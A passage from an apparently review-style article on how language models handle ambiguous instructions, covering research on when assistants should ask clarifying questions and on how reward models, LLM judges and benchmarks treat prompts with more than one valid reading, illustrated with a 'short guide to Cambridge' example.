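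If the most likely item has probability p, naming it immediately earns an average reward of 2p − 1, which is 0 when two jackets are equally likely. Asking a question that settles which item is meant leads to a reward of 0.9, so asking is better when p is below 95%.

An untrained Qwen2.5 7B did worse than a model that never asked questions, averaging 0.486 compared with 0.584. It asked a question in 52% of the clear cases but only 26% of the ambiguous ones. But it wasn't prompted to identify an item, and many of its questions were offers to do something else, such as adding an item to the cart.

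Khebour and Krishnaswamy then trained the model to copy an ideal questioner that was given the right item in advance. This raised the average reward to 0.938, and further reinforcement learning with GRPO did not improve it. In one of five GRPO runs, the model stopped asking second questions. GRPO can't distinguish a useful question from a redundant one in the same conversation because it gives every turn the same credit.

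Their own method keeps the language model fixed and trains a small additional component to choose between a question and an answer that the model has written. It earned 0.940. In cases that needed two questions, it stopped at the right time and named the right item 85% of the time, compared with 66% for GRPO. In cases that needed three or more, it did so 56% of the time, compared with 25% for GRPO.

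The component learned to ask a question when more than one item was still possible and to answer otherwise, and it followed this rule in over 99% of its decisions. The assistant had a list of the possible items, which contained only one item in clear cases, but a system that receives "Write a short guide to Cambridge" has no such list. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn from outcomes when to stop asking, but not that it can work out which readings exist.

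### Impatient users and real ones

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (October 2026), Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues tested a trained assistant with people. They started with detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details of each and rewrote the rest as a short request for an image. The assistant, based on Qwen3-8B, questioned a simulated user who knew the full description, then wrote its own description. Its reward was the share of hidden details it recovered, so recovering seven out of ten gave a reward of 0.7.

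Some of the simulated users answered every question, and others could lose patience and stop answering. With a budget of B questions, the chance that an impatient user answered no more than b of them was (b/B)^1.5. With a budget of ten, for example, 35% of impatient users answered no more than five questions. The researchers thought that training with impatient users might teach the assistant to ask its most valuable questions first.

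With patient users, training raised the share of recovered details from 28% to 78%. When the assistant couldn't ask anything, the share was about 14% before and after training, so the improvement came from better questions, not better guesses. Training with impatient users had no clear advantage. When test users were impatient, the assistant trained with impatient users recovered 66% of details, and the one trained with patient users recovered 69%.

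The researchers preregistered the study with people, recording their plans in advance. It included 76 participants and 456 rounds. In each round, a participant saw a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. Half of each person's rounds used the untrained model and half used the model trained with patient users.

| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
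|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in the dialogue | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

People got closer matches in less time with the trained assistant, although they read and wrote more words. Its questions were about 21 words longer. The reward limited the number of questions but not their length, which may have encouraged the assistant to ask for more in each one.

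This is the best evidence here that training with simulated users can help real people, but the simulation predicted the size of the benefit poorly. The study measured similarity in four ways, comparing descriptions and images. The trained assistant's advantage ranged from 0.040 to 0.195 in simulation, depending on the measure and the conditions, and from 0.014 to 0.034 with people. The two ranges are not fully comparable, partly because people wrote their own requests, typically 74 words long, and may have left out less information than the researchers had hidden in the simulation.

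People also answered fewer questions from the better assistant, whereas the simulated users' patience did not depend on how useful the questions were. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people stop answering once they feel they have communicated enough, and that future simulations should reflect this.

The participants could see a photograph throughout, so they always knew what they wanted. Someone who asks for a guide to Cambridge usually knows which city they mean, but may not have decided on a length or style. The study also did not measure whether people were more satisfied with the result, or whether they would have preferred to get an image immediately and correct it.

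None of these experiments measured how much a question inconveniences a user. Khebour and Krishnaswamy set the penalty for asking at 0.1, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the user limit message length. In the Cambridge example, a model with a penalty of 0.2 would ask at 60–40 but send the English guide at 90–10, while one with a penalty of 0.05 would ask in both cases.

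## Judges and benchmarks for instructions with more than one valid answer

Most benchmarks for reward models pair each instruction with one preferred response and one or more rejected responses, and count how often the model scores the preferred response higher. When an instruction is ambiguous, this accuracy cannot show whether a model represents more than one reading, and it can favour models that represent only one.

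### What accuracy leaves out

Suppose a benchmark includes the three Cambridge responses and treats the majority's choice in each pair as correct, so the correct order is A, C, B. A model that represents only the English reading gets all three pairs right. A model that scores both readings perfectly and ranks responses by their mean score puts C above A, so it gets one pair wrong. If the benchmark instead counts every annotator's choice, the English-only model scores 60%, the highest possible, and the two-reading model scores 53%.

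More informative measures include whether a model detects pairs that divide annotators, which Zhang and colleagues tested with AUROC, and how far its predicted scores are from the distribution of people's ratings. But neither measure separates different readings of an instruction from different tastes. Preference reversal, which Pitis and colleagues tested, checks more directly whether a model uses a stated reading.

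*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,097 items in which the best response changes with the prompt. Language models wrote four responses to each original prompt, varying stylistic features such as formality, length and technical detail, and then wrote a more specific prompt to suit each response. For a question about armed robbery, one specific prompt asks for a precise legal definition, and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. Because the four responses stay the same across these prompts, a model that ignored the prompt would pick the best response 25% of the time and get 50% of pairs right.

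The best of 24 reward models picked the right response from four options 49.27% of the time. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which does well on standard benchmarks, had the highest accuracy on pairs, at 69.97%. Current reward models therefore respond to such differences, but unreliably. The benchmark mostly tests style, and because each specific prompt already settles what the user wants, it doesn't test whether a model detects that the original prompt left this open.

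### How LLM judges treat divided pairs

Many developers use an LLM judge to compare language models. The judge is itself a language model, prompted to score or compare responses in place of a person. Zhang and colleagues argue that an ideal judge would declare a tie when people's preferences are likely to differ. They gave a judge the prompt from Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark, and counted how often it picked a winner.

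| Annotators' preferences | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Diverged | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Diverged strongly | 76.0% | 65.0% |

On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner as often when annotators disagreed as when they agreed, but much less often when most of them called a tie. It apparently could detect when two responses were equally good, but not when they would divide people. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner somewhat less often when annotators disagreed, though not when they disagreed most strongly.

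A tie may also be the wrong verdict. In the Cambridge example, A is better than B for 60% of people, and C is worth more than A on average. Calling either pair a tie would hide these differences. A judge that predicted the 60–40 split would be more useful than one that could only pick a winner or declare a tie.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how a judge scores different types of responses to ambiguous prompts. They took underspecified prompts from CocoNot, a collection of requests that models should not simply fulfil, and used GPT-4o to separate multi-answer responses from clarifying questions. The judge gave multi-answer responses an average of 8.48 out of 10 and clarifying questions 6.94. Like annotators who label single replies, the judge could not take into account the answer that would have followed a clarifying question.

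The researchers' last test used WildBench, a benchmark of real users' requests. For each prompt, their five-way rating classifier estimated how divisive the responses of five leading models were. The researchers then read the 50 prompts with the highest average divisiveness, about 5% of the benchmark. They found that 21 involved disagreement over whether to comply or refuse and 8 were underspecified. In 6 of those 8, one of the models asked for clarification, and its response lost in 5 of the 6.

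Five losses out of six are compatible with a true loss rate anywhere from 36% to nearly 100%, and the judges date from 2024. Eight of the 50 prompts (16%) were underspecified, which may be no more than a random selection would contain. In *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o labelled 18% of 3,580 queries from five other benchmarks as missing essential information. The two definitions differ, but the comparison suggests that ranking prompts by divisiveness mainly finds disputes about refusals.

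### Letting raters mark every defensible rating

Researchers usually validate a judge by comparing its ratings with people's. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) argues, however, that a single rater may consider several ratings reasonable because the item lacks context or the criterion is vague, a problem it calls rating indeterminacy. Most rating tasks force raters to pick one rating. The paper proposes letting them mark every rating they find reasonable, and calls the ratings they mark a response set.

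Suppose raters have to say whether response A, the guide to the English city, does what the user asked. Two very different populations can give the same forced answers:

| Population | Accept only "yes" | Accept both | Accept only "no" | Say "yes" when forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each rater thinks of one city | 60% | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| Most raters notice both cities | 20% | 80% | 0% | 60% |

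In the second population, raters who accept both answers pick one at random when forced to choose. Everyone in this population finds "yes" defensible, compared with 60% in the first. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices determine the response sets only if the task is fully specified, with an option for every possible set, such as a "maybe" for raters who accept both. Saravanan and colleagues similarly prove that forced choices hide people who have no preference.

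The difference can change which judge looks best. A judge that outputs only "yes" in 60% of runs and only "no" in the rest matches both populations perfectly on forced choices. But if a developer wants to keep every response that at least 90% of people find defensible, they would keep A based on the second population's ratings and discard it based on the judge's. Guerdan and colleagues therefore compare the share of people who accept each rating with the share of the judge's runs that accept it, and average the squared differences.

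Researchers tested commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, factual consistency and fluency. In the final version of the paper, which covers nine models, judges selected using forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those selected using response sets. In an earlier version with eight models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh on the toxicity task when forced choices were used. With response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions about which texts to filter were 30% less consistent with people's.

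For these results, the researchers had to assume how often someone who picked the negative rating would also have accepted the positive one, because the datasets contained only forced choices. They tried a range of rates based on how the judges behaved. When the rate was below about 0.2 to 0.3, comparing the full distributions of forced choices using KL divergence selected judges nearly as well as response sets did. The size of the problem therefore depends on a rate that nobody had measured for these tasks. Measuring it would take little extra data, since about 100 items with both forced-choice and response-set ratings were enough for nearly the full benefit in the experiments.

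Response sets still don't show which readings of the instruction a rater considered. A rater who accepts both "yes" and "no" may have noticed that the instruction could refer to either of two cities, or may be unsure how helpful a guide has to be to get a "yes".

### Giving judges the missing context

Malaviya and colleagues give the judge context that the query leaves out. Language models write follow-up questions to a query, such as "Do you have hypertension?" for "Is coffee good for you?", along with several plausible answers to each. The judge then receives one answer to each question. The study used 1,881 queries that three language models all labeled as needing context, with about nine questions per query. People who checked a sample considered about 76% of the questions important.

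The researchers compared three pairs of models in three settings: without context, with context only for the judges, and with context for both the judges and the models writing the responses. The table shows agreement, the average share of judgments that match the majority.

| Models compared | People: none | People: judges only | People: both | LLM judges: none | LLM judges: judges only | LLM judges: both |
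|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% | 68.0% | 78.3% | 74.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 66.0% | 71.3% | 74.7% | 64.0% | 74.6% | 74.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71.3% | 74.0% | 74.3% | 73.2% | 81.0% | 75.9% |

Context raised agreement in every comparison. The increase was statistically significant in all six comparisons for LLM judges, but in only one for people. Without context, people and LLM judges agreed little more than they would have by guessing. Three people choosing at random, each calling a tie one time in ten, would score 69% on this measure, as would five judges choosing at random without ties.

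Context also changed which model won. Without it, human judges preferred Gemini's response on 40 queries and GPT-4o's on 33, excluding ties and queries without a majority. When only the judges had context, Gemini still led, 47 to 38. GPT-4o led, 48 to 30, only when the models had context too. The reversal among human judges may therefore reflect GPT-4o's skill at using context more than a fairer judgment of the same responses. LLM judges, however, reversed their preference on the same responses when given context, from 53–39 for Gemini to 54–46 for GPT-4o.

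When judges and models both had context, human judges called more ties, while LLM judges called almost none. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that people see little reason to prefer one of two responses that both fit the context, whereas LLM judges check each stated requirement and decide on small differences. More agreement among LLM judges therefore does not always mean that one response is clearly better.

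Each query received only one set of answers, so the main experiment tests one reading at a time. A second experiment comes closer to testing several readings. In it, Gemini 1.5 Pro rated how relevant GPT-4o's default responses would be to different kinds of user. The responses seemed to suit Western and better-off users best, although Gemini's ratings correlated only weakly to moderately with people's. The same method, applied to "Write a short guide to Cambridge", would show which city a model assumes by default.

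A judge that scores one reading at a time can penalize multi-answer responses too heavily. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave their judge the user's intent, asked for a score from 0 to 10, and specified that an answer should not introduce irrelevant information. For someone who means the English city, half of response C is irrelevant. Some penalty is reasonable, since C is worth less than A to that person, but the developer should choose its size deliberately.

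### Predicting how people divide

A language model might also predict disagreement directly. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models with 8 to 671 billion parameters what share of annotators would choose each label. The data covered hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness preferences in HelpSteer2.

The models were poor at predicting which HelpSteer2 items people disagree on. The best correlation between predicted and actual variance was 0.23, so the predictions explained about 5% of the variation in disagreement. For hate speech, the best correlation was 0.46.

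Ni and colleagues also selected 200 items per dataset on which the minority made up between a third and a half of annotators. For HelpSteer2, the best language model's predicted share was off by 0.18 on average, while always answering "50%" would have been off by at most 0.17. Two small models trained on human labels did better, at 0.09 and 0.11, but their correlations on a random sample were close to zero, so they may have learned little more than to predict a near-even split.

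Asking ordinary chat models to reason step by step brought their predictions closer to the human split on these divided items in 70% of comparisons. But models from the DeepSeek-R1 series, which were trained to reason on problems with checkable answers, beat their ordinary counterparts in only 18%. In 40 examples the researchers read, the R1 models' reasoning usually relied on everyone applying the annotation guidelines in the same way, while the ordinary models' reasoning took account of people's different backgrounds. This fits the idea that training on problems with one right answer makes a model worse at predicting several, but the two kinds of model also differ in other ways.

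In 95% of comparisons, asking a model for a percentage identified divided items better than sampling ten answers and counting them. This is a reason to doubt methods that use repeated answers from one model in place of a group of annotators, as Padmakumar and colleagues did when they derived margins from ten judgments by Llama.

Example annotations from other items made the predictions for HelpSteer2 worse. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a study of how assistants handle private information, however, annotations of the same prompt brought LLM judges closer to one another and to the researchers' own labels for 60 responses. Such annotations could help a judge consider a reading it would have missed, but only after people have annotated that prompt.

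### Judges and people on contested items

Newer judges do not clearly outperform older ones on subjective ratings. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on ratings of code summaries, code readability and commit messages, which describe changes to a program. Each model was compared nine times with the best judge from the original studies, and agreed more closely with people's median rating in at most four of those comparisons.

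Selecting items because certain raters disagreed on them automatically lowers those raters' measured agreement but not anyone else's, so a judge can seem better than people on the items they dispute most. On code summaries to which all three raters gave different content scores, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median was 0.41 to 0.45, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the raters' agreement with one another was close to zero. But when He and colleagues put a human rater in the judge's place and used the other two to select the disputed summaries, that person had a similar lead. Any claim that a judge outperforms people on diverging pairs needs a control of this kind.

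### Removing divisive prompts or keeping them

Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from benchmarks of general ability. A judge that always picks a winner penalises a model for following a reasonable policy, such as asking whenever a request is unclear. Removing these prompts ends that penalty, but it also leaves no incentive to handle them well, so a model that always assumed the English city would not be penalised either.

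Removing every diverging pair would discard 39% of MultiPref, though unclear instructions contribute to only about a fifth of those pairs. In a study by He and colleagues, all six raters agreed on how well a commit message described the change for only 34 of 400 messages. Using a reward model to find divisive prompts avoids the cost of more annotators, but the best one Zhang and colleagues trained had an AUROC of only 0.648.

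Agreement among a few annotators is also an unreliable sign that a prompt is clear. If they happened to agree about the two Cambridge guides, the pair would stay in the benchmark with one city marked as correct. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) looked at the 2,885 MultiPref pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The experts and the crowdworkers chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these pairs.

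Jha treats this as a difference between the two groups, but with only two people in each, chance could also produce it. If all four annotators independently had a 60% probability of preferring A, the groups would choose opposite winners in 43% of the cases where both members of each group agreed. Either way, a benchmark that used only one of the groups would have recorded these items as unanimous.

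The alternative is to keep the prompt and accept several answers. RewardBench 2 does this in a subset called Ties. According to *FastGuide* (2026), the subset tests whether a model ranks every valid answer above the invalid ones, without requiring any order among the valid answers. Ties makes up only 102 of the benchmark's 1,865 cases, and researchers sometimes leave it out. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) excluded it because the study's judges had to choose one best response.

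Accepting several answers is fairer to minority readings, but it doesn't test whether a model represents them. A standard reward model, which gives each response a single score, would pass on the Cambridge instruction if it scored A, B and C above a guide to Oxford. To test for representation, the benchmark would also need to state which reading each answer fits. Su and Cardie used data that come close to this: 575 ambiguous questions and 2,460 rewrites that each isolate one reading. A reward model that represents the readings should score an answer high for the matching rewrite and low for the others. *MARCH* (2025) covers ambiguous questions that take several steps to answer, and its LLM judge's scores correlated strongly with people's on 300 items.

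Benchmarks that include several readings of an instruction take more work to build, because someone has to find the readings and write an answer for each. Like the recall reward that Saparina and Lapata use, these benchmarks treat all readings as equally common unless their developers record how common each is.

A compromise is to keep disputed items but give them less weight. He and colleagues propose a score that compares a judge with individual raters and weights each item by how much more closely the raters agree than random scores would. Messages with low agreement make up half of one of their datasets but receive 17% of the weight. This suits noisy ratings, but two clear readings can lower agreement just as noise does, so the Cambridge instruction would also get less weight. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) instead gives equal weight to all 600 annotations by five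 people. But the study first excluded a sixth annotator for agreeing less with the others, and someone with a minority reading would also agree less.

Removing or down-weighting disputed prompts is defensible for a leaderboard of general ability if its developers report how many prompts they affected. It makes little sense for testing reward models that are meant to represent several readings, because it removes the cases being tested. For those models, a benchmark entry for "Write a short guide to Cambridge" should contain both readings, an estimate of how common each is, and the value of every response under each. Researchers could then check whether the model prefers response A when the context names England and response B when it names Massachusetts, and whether it predicts a 60–40 split when the context names neither.
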